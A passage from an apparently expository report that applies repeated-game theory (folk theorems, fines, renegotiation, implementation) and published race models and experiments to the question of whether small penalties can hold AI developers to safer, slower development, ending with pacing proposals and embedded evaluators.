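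The coordination game meets this condition, since each developer earns 20 when both choose Fast and 10 when both choose Safe, and both outcomes are equilibria. The developers can therefore credibly use Fast in the final stages as a reward and Safe as a punishment. They could even sustain a pointless mismatch in the first of four stages by choosing Fast in the other three if both follow the plan, and Safe if either deviates. A developer who deviates gains at most 20 in the first stage and loses 30 over the next three.

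Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, weakened the condition so that only one player needs to have two equilibrium payoffs, as long as that player's behaviour can then be used to reward or punish a second player, and so on through the group. The prisoner's dilemma and the deadlock game do not meet even this weaker condition, because each has only one equilibrium when played once.

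Even a small outside penalty can sustain cooperation. Benoît and Krishna treat any long game as a repeated game followed by an "end-game", and ask how much a player can lose in the end-game for earlier misbehaviour. In one of their examples, two players earn 2 each by cooperating and nothing by both defecting, while a lone defector earns 5 and leaves the other with −3. At the start, both players pay into a fund that grows with interest to 6 by the end. Each then proposes how to divide the fund, and they receive the money only if their proposals match. Each player can therefore have 3 at stake, which equals the gain from defecting once. If the game is long, the initial payments are tiny.

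The penalty can be smaller still if the players move more often. When they revise their choices daily instead of yearly, a defection brings only a day's gain before the other player can respond. Benoît and Krishna prove that any positive fund is sufficient if moves are frequent enough. For games in which players can depart from an agreement by a very small amount, such as firms choosing how much to produce, they conclude that a penny to share at the end would do, given enough repetitions and patience.

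This is the closest counterpart to the Abreu–Matsushima result for players who can observe each other. Like every folk theorem, it applies only to outcomes that give each player a higher payoff than they can guarantee themselves, so the small penalty cannot sustain Safe in a deadlock game.

### Combining a fine with patience

Each round of Fernández Domingos and Han's race is a deadlock game. Each developer earns 2 if both choose Fast and 1 if both choose Safe. If only one chooses Fast, that developer earns 2.4 and the other gets 0.6. Leaving aside the prize and the risk of a setback, a developer can guarantee 2 per round by always choosing Fast, so the players cannot sustain mutual Safe by punishing each other. Taking turns on Safe would not work either, because the two developers earn a total of 3 when only one chooses Fast and 4 when both do. Any use of Safe would therefore leave at least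 one of them below the guaranteed average of 2.

Suppose a regulator charges f every time a developer chooses Fast. In a single round, f has to exceed 1.4 to make Safe the better choice whatever the rival does. In repeated play, a lower charge can sustain Safe if the developers also punish each other. With f at 1.2, each developer gets 1 if both choose Safe and 0.8 if both choose Fast, while a developer that chooses Fast alone gets 1.2. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that switches from Safe to Fast gains 0.2 once, but if the rival responds with Fast for good, it gets 0.2 less in every later round. A developer with a discount factor of at least 0.5 therefore has no reason to switch.

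For any charge f between 1 and 1.4, a player who leaves gains 1.4 − f immediately and loses f − 1 in each later round. To deter leaving, the discount factor must therefore be at least (1.4 − f)/0.4.

| Charge per round | Each keeps if both choose Fast | A lone Fast developer keeps | Discount factor needed for Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 1 or more | 1.4 or more | No discount factor below 1 is enough |
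| 1.04 | 0.96 | 1.36 | 0.9 |
| 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.75 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.25 |
| Above 1.4 | Below 0.6 | Below 1 | None, since Safe is always the better choice |

Patience allows the regulator to reduce the charge of 1.4 by almost 0.4, or a little under 30%, but the charge must stay above 1, which is what each developer gains when both move from Safe to Fast. If the charge is below 1, a developer can guarantee itself a payoff of more than 1 by choosing Fast, whatever its rival threatens. Charges for each violation therefore cannot sustain Safe in a deadlock game if they are small in the sense used so far.

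When the charge is between 1 and 1.4, Fast also remains an equilibrium, so two developers who expect it from each other will keep choosing it and paying the charge. They can escape more easily if they are patient. With a charge of 1.2 and a discount factor of 0.9, a developer choosing between the trigger strategy and permanent Fast should pick the trigger strategy if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. At a discount factor of 0.5, it would have to be certain that its rival will.

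The trigger also relies on each developer seeing what the other does. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studies equilibria that hold for every sufficiently high discount factor, so that nobody needs to know its exact value. When players observe each other perfectly, such equilibria still support a wide range of outcomes, and the trigger strategy is one of them. With imperfect information, they support a much narrower range. In one of the paper's examples, the players see only a public signal that is favourable with probability 0.9 if both cooperate, 0.8 if one defects and 0.1 if both do. A single defection is hard to detect, and an unfavourable signal does not reveal who was responsible, so any punishment has to hurt both players. If each player instead receives a private signal, and the errors in the two signals are independent, the only equilibrium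 of this kind in the prisoner's dilemma is permanent defection.

### Renegotiation

The main objection to these arrangements is that the developers can talk to each other. After a departure, both may prefer a fresh start to a punishment that hurts them both. If they expect to agree on a fresh start, the threat of punishment won't deter either of them. If Safe is worse for both developers than some alternative, they could also agree to abandon it.

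Game theorists have turned the objection into formal tests. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if no future it prescribes is worse for every player than another future it prescribes. It is strongly renegotiation-proof if, in addition, no other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium ever gives every player more.

In the coordination game, "Safe in every stage, whatever has happened" passes the weak test because it prescribes the same future after every history, so the developers have nothing better within the plan to switch to. It fails the strong test because "Fast in every stage" also passes the weak test and gives both developers twice the payoff.

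*Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games* (1993) examines the problem in games of fixed length, where one can reason back from the end. Without a fine, two developers who can talk will agree on Fast in the last stage of the coordination game, whatever they did earlier. Since their earlier choices don't affect that agreement, they have no threat to use in the stage before, so they agree on Fast there too, and so on back to the beginning. With the single fine of 50, they have to get past the fine, but they can do so by letting A lead, and each then earns more than on Safe.

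The simple trigger strategy in the fined deadlock game fails even the weak test. With a charge of 1.2, its punishment leaves both developers earning 0.8 per round for ever, and both would rather go back to earning 1. The standard solution is a punishment that benefits the injured party. Suppose A chooses Fast out of turn. In the next round A has to choose Safe while B chooses Fast, and then both return to Safe. A earns 0.6 in the punishment round and B earns 1.2 after the charge, so B has no reason to let A off. A gains 0.2 by leaving Safe and loses 0.4 one round later, which deters a developer with a discount factor of at least 0.5. Such a developer would also accept the punishment, because choosing Fast again would earn 0.8 instead of 0.6 but bring the same 0.4 loss in the following round.

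This plan needs no more patience than the trigger strategy. It also passes the strong test, since no other pattern of play gives both developers more than 1 after the charge. The public fares less well from the punishment, which is a round in which B plays Fast.

A second reply is that talk after a broken agreement may have little influence. A developer that has just profited from leaving Safe has an obvious interest in proposing to forget about it, and a rival that accepts encourages it to leave again. This reply is a reasonable defence of punishments, but it is much weaker against a proposal to move jointly from Safe to Fast in the coordination game. That proposal is easy to believe because a developer that secretly meant to stay on Safe would lose by persuading its rival to switch, since a mismatch earns nothing.

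It is more dependable to make the charge large enough that Safe is no longer inferior. The charge must be above 1 per round in the fined deadlock game and above 10 per stage in the ten-stage coordination game. The developers then gain nothing by renegotiating with each other, although they would still like to renegotiate with the regulator.

### Repeated implementation

A similar problem arises in implementation theory. Lee and Sabourian (2011), in *Efficient Repeated Implementation*, consider a planner who wants to apply the same rule in every period, forever. Circumstances change randomly between periods and only the players observe them, so the planner has to design procedures that get the players to reveal what they know. The planner can change the procedure based on the players' past actions, and wants every Nash equilibrium to produce the outcome the rule prescribes.

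The negative result applies only to a rule whose prescribed outcomes could be assigned to circumstances differently, possibly with mixtures over time, so that every player gets a higher average payoff. In that case, sufficiently patient players will have an equilibrium that departs from the rule, whatever procedures the planner uses.

Suppose a regulator wants developers to play Fast in ordinary periods and Safe in dangerous ones, and the two kinds of period are equally likely. Fast pays each developer 20 in an ordinary period and 15 in a dangerous one, while Safe always pays 10. Developers who follow the regulator's rule average 15 each. If they all behaved as though every period were ordinary, they would always play Fast and average 17.5.

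Lee and Sabourian prove the result by supposing that some set of procedures did work. Those procedures would have an equilibrium in which the developers revealed the danger and averaged 15. The developers could agree to act in every dangerous period as they would in an ordinary period of that equilibrium. If either broke this agreement, both would go back to the original equilibrium. The defector might gain once but could then expect an average of about 15 instead of the 17.5 from the agreement. If both are patient, neither defects, so the procedures have an equilibrium that the regulator did not want.

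The theorem does not rule out "always Safe", which is trivially efficient within its own range because it prescribes only one outcome. Lee and Sabourian note that any constant rule is trivially implementable because their planner can impose it. A regulator with that power would not need fines. In the running example, however, the developers choose the standards themselves, and the theorem has no direct bearing on whether penalties can hold them to Safe. It does count against a rule that relaxes the standard whenever developers report that the danger is low.

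Their findings are positive for rules that are efficient within their range. With three or more players, a discount factor above one half and a mild further condition, they construct procedures under which every equilibrium in pure strategies gives players the intended payoffs from the second period on. Each player reports the circumstances and a number. The procedure continues as long as everyone reports zero, but if only one player reports a positive number, that player receives a fixed sequence of outcomes worth exactly as much to them as the rule's outcomes. So no player settles for less than the rule would give them, and if the rule is efficient, they cannot all get more.

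The negative result also weakens if the regulator has other sources of information or the relationship has an end. Lee and Sabourian say that collusion survives if the regulator has a sufficiently small chance of learning the true circumstances after each period, which leaves open what better monitoring could achieve. According to *Repeated Nash Implementation*, repetition over a finite horizon makes implementation easier than in a single period, because the regulator can reward a player for betraying a collusive plan before the player gains from it. The gain from future collusion outweighs any such reward only when the horizon is infinite and the discount factor is close to one.

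### Scouting before a choice

Observation can also undermine Safe before anyone has acted. In Kuhle (2026), *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, two players each prepare an action, receive a noisy signal of what the other has prepared, and then decide whether to go ahead. If either wants to revise, both start again, and the delay slightly reduces the eventual payoffs. Each player has a small chance of preparing the higher-payoff action by mistake.

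Kuhle shows that as the signals become precise and revising takes little from a player's payoff, the probability of ending in the better-paying equilibrium approaches one. This holds in every equilibrium of the game with mistakes, even if the other outcome is risk-dominant. The main analysis covers the stag hunt, but Kuhle adds that the results also hold, under easier conditions, in games where both kinds of mismatch pay the same. The running example, whose better-paying equilibrium is Fast, is such a game, apart from a technical requirement that a mismatch pay slightly more than zero.

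This happens because waiting becomes profitable. Suppose B normally prepares Safe but has a 1% chance of preparing Fast in each attempt, and A can read B's preparations almost perfectly. If A also prepares Safe, A expects about 99. A can instead prepare Fast every time and go ahead only when B appears to have done the same. If each revision takes 0.1% off the payoffs, this strategy is worth about 182 to A. If each revision takes off 1%, it is worth about 100, barely more than Safe, and with larger deductions A does better to stay on Safe. In this model, a regulator who wants Safe would prefer preparations that are hard to observe or that carry a large deduction when revised.

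The result depends on each player being able to refuse to go ahead. In the stag hunt, all the original equilibria return if either player can force both plans through without being penalized for it. Kuhle finds that this exception largely disappears when every mismatch gives the same low payoff, because a player then gains nothing by forcing one.

Kuhle also reviews earlier models in which players move at different times. Several favour the better-paying outcome for a related reason. Once one player commits to it, the other can safely follow, much as B follows A after the single fine. All of these results concern payoffs after any penalties. In the undivided coordination game, a charge above 100 on each developer that chooses Fast would make Safe the better-paying equilibrium, and scouting might then favour Safe. Kuhle's theorem does not cover that case, because it assumes that every payoff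 is positive and a developer who chose Fast alone would lose money.

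## Models and experiments on races between AI developers

How much a small penalty can do depends on which game AI developers are playing, and that game is usually taken to be a prisoner's dilemma. The commentator Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a safety treaty between the United States and China would be extremely unstable. A lead of a few months in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual work, could be decisive, and either country could break the treaty to get it. Another commentator, Hunter Ash, points out that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but thinks that building AGI and "firing" it are the same act. If so, a country that holds back would have nothing to retaliate with. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also starts from a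 prisoner's dilemma between the two countries. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in the dominant equilibrium each country sabotages the other.

The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Aschenbrenner and Ash to disagree with them. In its model, two sides each choose to build AGI or pause. The winner may lose control of its AI, which is a disaster for both. Suppose each side's payoff is 100 for winning, −100 for losing, −900 for a disaster, and 0 if both pause. If both build, each is equally likely to win.

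| Chance that the winner loses control | Both pause | Build alone | Pause alone | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 50 | −140 | −45 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | −180 | −90 |
| 20% | 0 | −100 | −260 | −180 |

With a 5% chance of disaster, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 10%, a side that expects the other to pause does best to pause too, so the game is a stag hunt. The threshold depends only on how bad a disaster is compared with how good winning is, and would be 50% if the two were equally large.

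The essay concludes that a treaty in a stag hunt would not strictly need enforcement, as long as each side could verify that the other was complying. This is demanding, because building is still the best reply to a rival who builds. At these payoffs, a side that thinks its rival is equally likely to build or pause should build unless the risk is above about 18%.

A small penalty could matter near the threshold. At a 9% risk, a penalty of 10 on whoever builds is enough to make pausing an equilibrium, though building also remains an equilibrium until the penalty passes 91. Pausing is never Pareto-inferior at these payoffs, but it can be if the winner gains more than the loser loses and the risk is low. The race is then a deadlock game.

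One reader of the essay objected that some decision-makers may value winning at least as much as they fear disaster, for example because they hope AI will extend their own lives. Two leaders who face the same risk could then be playing different games, because they value the outcomes differently.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether racing is in a country's own interest. It argues that people overestimate the benefits of racing and underestimate the dangers, and that racing makes rivals more likely to race. The prisoner's dilemma leaves out that last effect because it treats the rival's choice as fixed.

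### The race model of Han and colleagues

The Anh Han and three co-authors published a race model in 2020 in which the speed of unsafe work and the risk of an accident determine which game the developers play. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a two-player version. The developers work towards a target 100 steps away. In each round, a developer chooses either Safe, which costs 1 and moves it forward one step, or Fast, which costs nothing and moves it forward 1.5 steps. The developers share a market worth 4 per round in proportion to their speed, but most of the money is in a final prize of 10,000. A developer who reaches the target using Fast may suffer a disaster that wipes out all its earnings.

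Two Safe developers reach the target in 100 rounds and split the prize, so each averages 50 per round. Two Fast developers finish in about 67 rounds and average 75 each. A Fast developer racing a Safe one averages 150, and the Safe one gets none of the prize. These figures don't account for disasters.

If the small market payoffs are ignored, developers get higher payoffs when both play Safe than when both play Fast once the risk of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/s, where s is the speed of Fast. At a speed of 1.5, this threshold is one third. Below that risk, the race is a deadlock game. Between one third and two thirds, it is a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer whose rival plays Safe still does better by playing Fast. Above two thirds, it is an equilibrium for both to play Safe, but Fast remains risk-dominant until the risk reaches 1 − 1/(3s), or about 78%.

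Han and colleagues simulate 100 developers who tend to copy whoever is earning more, rather than assuming that developers work out their best choice. Without penalties or agreements, the population settles mostly on Fast whenever the risk is below 78%. They call the range from one third to 78% the dilemma zone, because developers in that range would earn more if they all chose Safe.

They treat Fast as the socially desirable outcome below one third. But the model counts only the developers' payoffs, and a disaster harms only the developer who caused it. If a disaster also harmed outsiders, Safe could still be better for society in this zone. The runs they describe as over-regulation are therefore closest to the case of a regulator trying to enforce a Pareto-inferior standard.

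### Fines on speed, rewards and commitments

In this model, either a rival or an institution penalises a developer for choosing Fast by slowing it down. A rival that does this also loses some speed. In earlier work, Han and his co-authors found that this kind of punishment by rivals can promote Safe in the dilemma zone. But if it slows the punisher only a little and the punished developer a lot, it also suppresses Fast where the risk is low. A regulator could avoid this by punishing only in the dilemma zone, but it would need to know the risk and the speed of development, and Han and colleagues doubt that anyone will know these early enough.

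They tested speed cuts of 0.5 and 1 imposed by an institution. Both are large, since even a cut of 0.5 removes Fast's whole speed advantage. A smaller cut has much less effect in a race that the fastest developer wins outright. With a cut of 0.1 per round, a lone Fast developer needs about 71 rounds instead of 67 but still finishes well ahead of a Safe rival. The risk at which it becomes an equilibrium for both developers to play Safe falls only from 67% to 64%. A cut of 0.4 lowers it to about 55%. At 0.5 the two developers tie, and both playing Safe is an equilibrium at almost any risk. The lost steps accumulate, but most of their deterrent effect comes when they change who wins.

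Rewards can narrow the same gap without slowing anyone. If a subsidy raised the speed of Safe from 1 to 1.2, two Safe developers would each average 60 per round from the prize. They would then earn more than two Fast developers at any risk above 20%, and both choosing Safe would be an equilibrium at any risk above 60%.

Han and colleagues mainly propose a voluntary commitment. Before the race, two developers can agree to choose Safe throughout, and only a developer who breaks the agreement is punished. A developer can also refuse to commit and openly choose Fast. In the version where rivals do the punishing, the most important strategy is to commit, keep the agreement and punish those who break it, but choose Fast against anyone who refuses to commit.

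In the simulations, developers who openly choose Fast take over when the risk is low. Developers who commit and punish cheats do best in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and at higher risks most developers choose Safe without committing. If punishing harms the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survive. Results are similar when an institution does the punishing. A speed cut of 0.5 is less effective in the dilemma zone than a cut of 1, but without commitments it also causes less over-regulation.

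Voluntary commitments avoid over-regulation because developers who prefer Fast can decline to make them. At a 10% risk, two committed developers average 51 per round including the market payoffs, while two who openly choose Fast average about 69. At a 50% risk, two who choose Fast average only about 39. Voluntary commitments backed by penalties can therefore help developers escape a prisoner's dilemma, but they cannot hold developers to a standard that both would rather abandon.

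### An experiment with risk that accumulates

Fernández Domingos and Han tested a shorter version of this race on people. They recruited 471 participants through the online platform Prolific, and 340 completed the study. Each participant first chose among six gambles that measured their attitude to risk, then played the role of a company competing with one other participant.

Each round, the two players chose at the same time and then saw each other's choice, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from then on. As in the earlier model, Safe moved a player one step and Fast moved a player 1.5 steps. The prize of 100 was worth £2, and participants could earn a bonus of up to £5 on top of a fixed £2.

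A player's chance of losing everything was the maximum risk for the group (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Fast. In a nine-round race, each Fast choice therefore added a ninth of the maximum.

This works as an accumulating penalty. Constant Safe play gives both players a higher payoff than constant Fast play only when the maximum risk exceeds about 13%, so Safe is Pareto-inferior to Fast in the 10% group but not in the other two.

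| Maximum risk | Each expects if both always choose Safe | Each expects if both always choose Fast | Risk added by one Fast choice in nine rounds | Share of Fast choices from round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 1.1 points | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 6.7 points | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 10 points | 56% |

The results supported neither of the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Participants were no less likely to choose Fast at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and their attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Participants in the 10% group chose Fast more often, but the researchers added that group later and it had a different mix of nationalities. From the second round on, the differences between groups were not statistically significant after controlling for nationality and other characteristics.

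The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, comes from exploratory analysis. The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's choice in the previous round. If the rival had chosen Fast, the odds of the player choosing it were more than twice as high.

The evidence on the effect of falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Fast were about a third higher for each additional step behind (p = 0.048). This result was not significant without a control for the player's first choice. Players who had just chosen Fast were, if anything, more likely to choose it again when they were further ahead. In the statistical model the researchers had planned in advance, the effects of the rival's last choice and of race position both narrowly missed significance.

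The rules also gave players who were behind a reason to choose Fast. Only winners and players who tied risked losing everything, so someone who expected to lose could choose Fast to earn more and perhaps catch up, without facing that risk unless they did catch up. Fear of falling behind may have played a part, but players who only followed the incentives would have behaved in much the same way. A fine for choosing Fast, charged in every round regardless of who won, would have applied to losing players too.

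### Why the first unsafe choice matters most

Each use of Fast in the experiment adds the same risk, but not the same gain. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who chooses Fast in the first round and Safe afterwards stays half a step ahead, wins the whole prize and earns 110.4 before accounting for the risk, compared with 59 for choosing Safe in every round. Choosing Fast in all nine rounds earns 121.6. The first use of Fast therefore provides about 82% of the extra earnings from choosing Fast throughout, but only a ninth of the risk.

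A single choice of Fast would have to carry a 47% chance of losing everything to be deterred, but it carries only a 10% chance even when the maximum risk is 90%. Always choosing Safe was therefore not an equilibrium in any of the three groups, even though its payoffs were much higher than those of mutual Fast in two of them. A regulator who knew that a small lead could decide the race would want a high first penalty, whereas graduated sanctions usually start low.

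A rival who responds to the other player's moves can make up for some of this weakness. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four strategies: always Safe, always Fast, and two that copy the rival's last move after opening with either Safe or Fast. At a maximum risk of 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to open with Safe and then copy, which keeps both on Safe throughout. A player who always chooses Fast against this strategy wins a nine-round race, but has an expected payoff of only about 12 after accounting for the risk, while the loser keeps 16.6. At maximum risks of 10% and 60%, both players choose Fast from the start in every equilibrium.

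Participants' behaviour was far from the prediction for the 90% group. The researchers could match it more closely by assuming that people often switched strategies at random and paid little attention to payoffs when copying others. If that is right, modest changes to the penalty would have had little effect in this experiment. The experiment did not test a penalty from a regulator, and it does not show how experienced companies would respond to a real fine.

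### When the disaster falls on everyone

In the Han models, a developer can lose its earnings through its own unsafe choices, but an AI disaster might harm every developer, including careful ones. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. A firm that spends more on speed has a better chance of reaching AGI first, but has less left to reduce the risk of disaster.

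Splitting the same total resources among more firms makes the race faster and more dangerous. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. According to *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a University of Chicago article about the study, they do so because a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win.

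The threat of a shared disaster can be a poor deterrent to racing. Suppose the prize is worth 100, a disaster costs each of two firms 900, and the chance of disaster is 20% if both race. Each firm then expects to lose 140. If one drops out, the other is sure to reach AGI and the chance of disaster falls only to 18%. The firm that dropped out then expects to lose 162, so it does better to race.

A charge of just over 22 for racing would reverse that choice, although an expected disaster cost of 180 does not, because dropping out avoids the whole charge but reduces the expected disaster cost by only 18. Penalties can therefore be small relative to the disaster and still affect a firm's behaviour, as long as they depend on the firm's own actions.

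*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which firms choose when to invest and deploy. The expected loss from a disaster is the same for the leader and the follower, so it drops out when a firm decides whether to move first. This creates a "suicide region" in which firms race despite expecting to lose money. In the model, well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment even if the risk is existential. Verification is less reliable because it slows the race during development but makes the final stage less stable.

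A firm may also want to commit to moving more slowly. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, other firms should respond by slowing down too, and all can end up better off. Safe is not Pareto-inferior in that case, and firms may have a selfish reason to ask for common rules.

But their results also suggest that penalties could be dangerous if they drain firms' resources. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the money on safety. Collecting large fines from those firms might therefore raise the risk. A fine that deterred Fast without anyone having to pay it would avoid this problem.

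*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary scheme that would put part of the surplus from the race into a fund to speed up safety research, until racing no longer has a negative expected value. The payments accumulate, but they work by making the technology safer. Developers who expect to earn more outside the scheme could decline to join.

### When a weak safety rule lowers safety

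Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how a rule that asks for a little more safety can reduce it when two companies contribute to the same product. In their model, a generalist builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist then adapts it for a particular use. Customers pay more for a safer product. The companies share the revenue, but each pays for its own safety work, and that cost rises with the square of the amount of safety it adds.

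In the simplest example, revenue equals the product's final level of safety. If the companies split revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25 to the product's safety, which reaches 0.5. Each earns 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

If a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.49, the generalist can stop investing, because the specialist will have to reach that level alone. The specialist still makes a tiny profit, so it complies. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245, and the final product is less safe than it was before the rule.

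With an equal split, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. A requirement above 0.5 raises safety, and one below 0.375 changes nothing because the generalist would lose too much revenue by letting safety fall that far. Laufer and colleagues prove that, whenever the companies share the revenue, some requirement below the unregulated level will lower safety if it applies only to the specialist. The range of such requirements is narrower when the specialist keeps more of the revenue. In a larger example with three specialists, a rule for specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three markets.

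This result is about weak standards with strict penalties, but a small fine can have the same effect. Suppose the standard requires safety of 0.4 and the specialist pays only 0.002, about 1% of its revenue, for missing it. The generalist can cut its contribution from 0.25 to about 0.11. Without the fine, the specialist would then stop at about 0.36, but going from there to 0.4 costs it less than the fine, so it meets the standard. The generalist ends up slightly better off, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

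The remedy is to regulate both companies. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist must deliver 1, the product becomes twice as safe and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both companies already wanted this outcome, but neither could trust the other to invest enough. The rule works as a commitment device, much like a charge in a prisoner's dilemma. This advantage depends on customers paying for safety.

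### What the penalties have in common

Few of these models cover developers who would all earn more from Fast. In most of them, developers would welcome a way to hold one another to a safer choice. None of the models uses the Abreu–Matsushima mechanism's single fine on whoever leaves Safe first.

| Model | Penalty | When it applies | Who imposes it | Is Safe inferior for the developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
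| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | Disaster shared by both sides | Once, at the end | Nobody, as it comes from the technology | Only if the risk is low and winning gains more than losing costs |
| Han and colleagues | Loss of all earnings, and cuts in speed | Loss at the end, cuts during the race | The technology, and a rival or institution | Yes, below a risk of about one third |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | Growing risk of losing all earnings | Builds each round, applies once at the end | The rules of the experiment | Yes, in the 10% group |
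| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Disaster shared by all firms | Once, if AGI goes wrong | Nobody, as it comes from the technology | No, all can gain from a slower race |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Shared disaster, and possible liability | Once, after deployment | The technology, and whoever enforces liability | Not in the suicide region, where racing loses money |
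| Laufer and colleagues | Strict penalty for missing a minimum standard | Once per contribution | A regulator | No, both can gain from stronger rules |

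## Whether AI developers meet the conditions

No published work appears to apply the Abreu–Matsushima mechanism to AI developers, so figures for such a scheme must be based on assumed payoffs. There is more evidence about its practical conditions, because several leading developers said in late 2026 that they wanted to slow down.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued in September that developers should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within about nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

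A small fine is enough in the running example because a developer that is the only one to leave Safe has an incompatible product and earns nothing. AI models mostly don't have to be compatible, and a customer can switch to a new Google model whether or not Anthropic has released one. CoinGape's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model* (2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer that is the only one to choose Fast can therefore expect to gain, which makes the race more like a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock game.

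Which case applies depends on whether developers would be better off if they all slowed down. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, thinks they would, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese-language article. Each more capable model costs far more than the last, so investors could see a clearer path to profit if companies spent less on the race. If Albergotti is right, Safe is not Pareto-inferior and developers have a reason to want penalties. The endorsements in September also suggest he is right, although a company gives up little by endorsing a slowdown that has not begun.

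### Cutting the gain into pieces

Model releases are an obvious way to divide the race into stages. One proposal is a phased slowdown, in which the minimum gap between every developer's major releases grows after each release, perhaps by two weeks, until it reaches an agreed limit.

Suppose developers now release a model every six weeks, and the minimum gap rises to eight weeks, then ten, then twelve. A developer that kept to its old pace would gain two weeks on the first release, four on the second and six on the third. The early steps add little delay, and developers can shorten the gap again if a rival breaks the agreement. But the gain from breaking it grows at each step while the mechanism's fines stay the same size, so a fine that is large enough for the first release may be too small for the third.

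A rule about releases also leaves developers free to train new models and use them internally. Amodei is especially concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. He wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

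Waiting periods could divide the gain into quite small pieces. If a new model makes research 10% faster than the previous one, a developer that ignores a 60-day wait gains about six days of research. In the mechanism, the earnings from different pieces add up, but these gains may build on each other. A developer that skips one wait may finish its next model sooner, then use that model to finish the following one sooner too. The Straits Times also reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

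Dividing the race into more stages does not reduce the fine needed if the first to finish wins a large prize and any lead is enough to win it. Suppose the prize is 100, two developers who tie split it, and using Fast once puts a developer ahead of a rival who always chooses Safe. Using Fast once then raises the developer's earnings from 50 to 100, whether the race has ten stages or a hundred, so the fine has to be above 50 in both cases.

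Small penalties can more easily deter cheating if a small lead only improves a developer's chance of winning the prize. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each week of lead raises that chance by one percentage point. Each week of lead is then worth 1, so a penalty of slightly more than 1 per week would remove the temptation to cheat. The penalty would have to apply every week, because a single small one would not outweigh the gain from repeated cheating.

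Some evidence suggests that small leads have not been decisive so far. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, cites Amodei's statement that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. Anthropic still went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to UA.News. This is only one case, and a lead could matter much more once AI systems can build their own successors.

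### Seeing violations and putting them in order

To fine whoever leaves Safe first, a regulator has to know what each developer did and when. Release dates are public, but training is much harder to observe. In November, Anthropic said that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks. A Tech Trenches post objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see pretraining begin. The post accepts that some delay took place, because Anthropic had also disclosed a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

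Amodei's main answer to this problem is embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. In his follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

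Evaluators need to be independent of the companies they check. Anthropic has proposed that each developer hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it, according to The Decoder. A system would rate evaluators and assign them to companies so that developers couldn't choose the most lenient one. Developers would also have to report serious security incidents within 15 days. If a similar deadline applied to violations of a pacing rule, the first report might not concern the first violation, so the regulator would need reliable records of when each violation happened.

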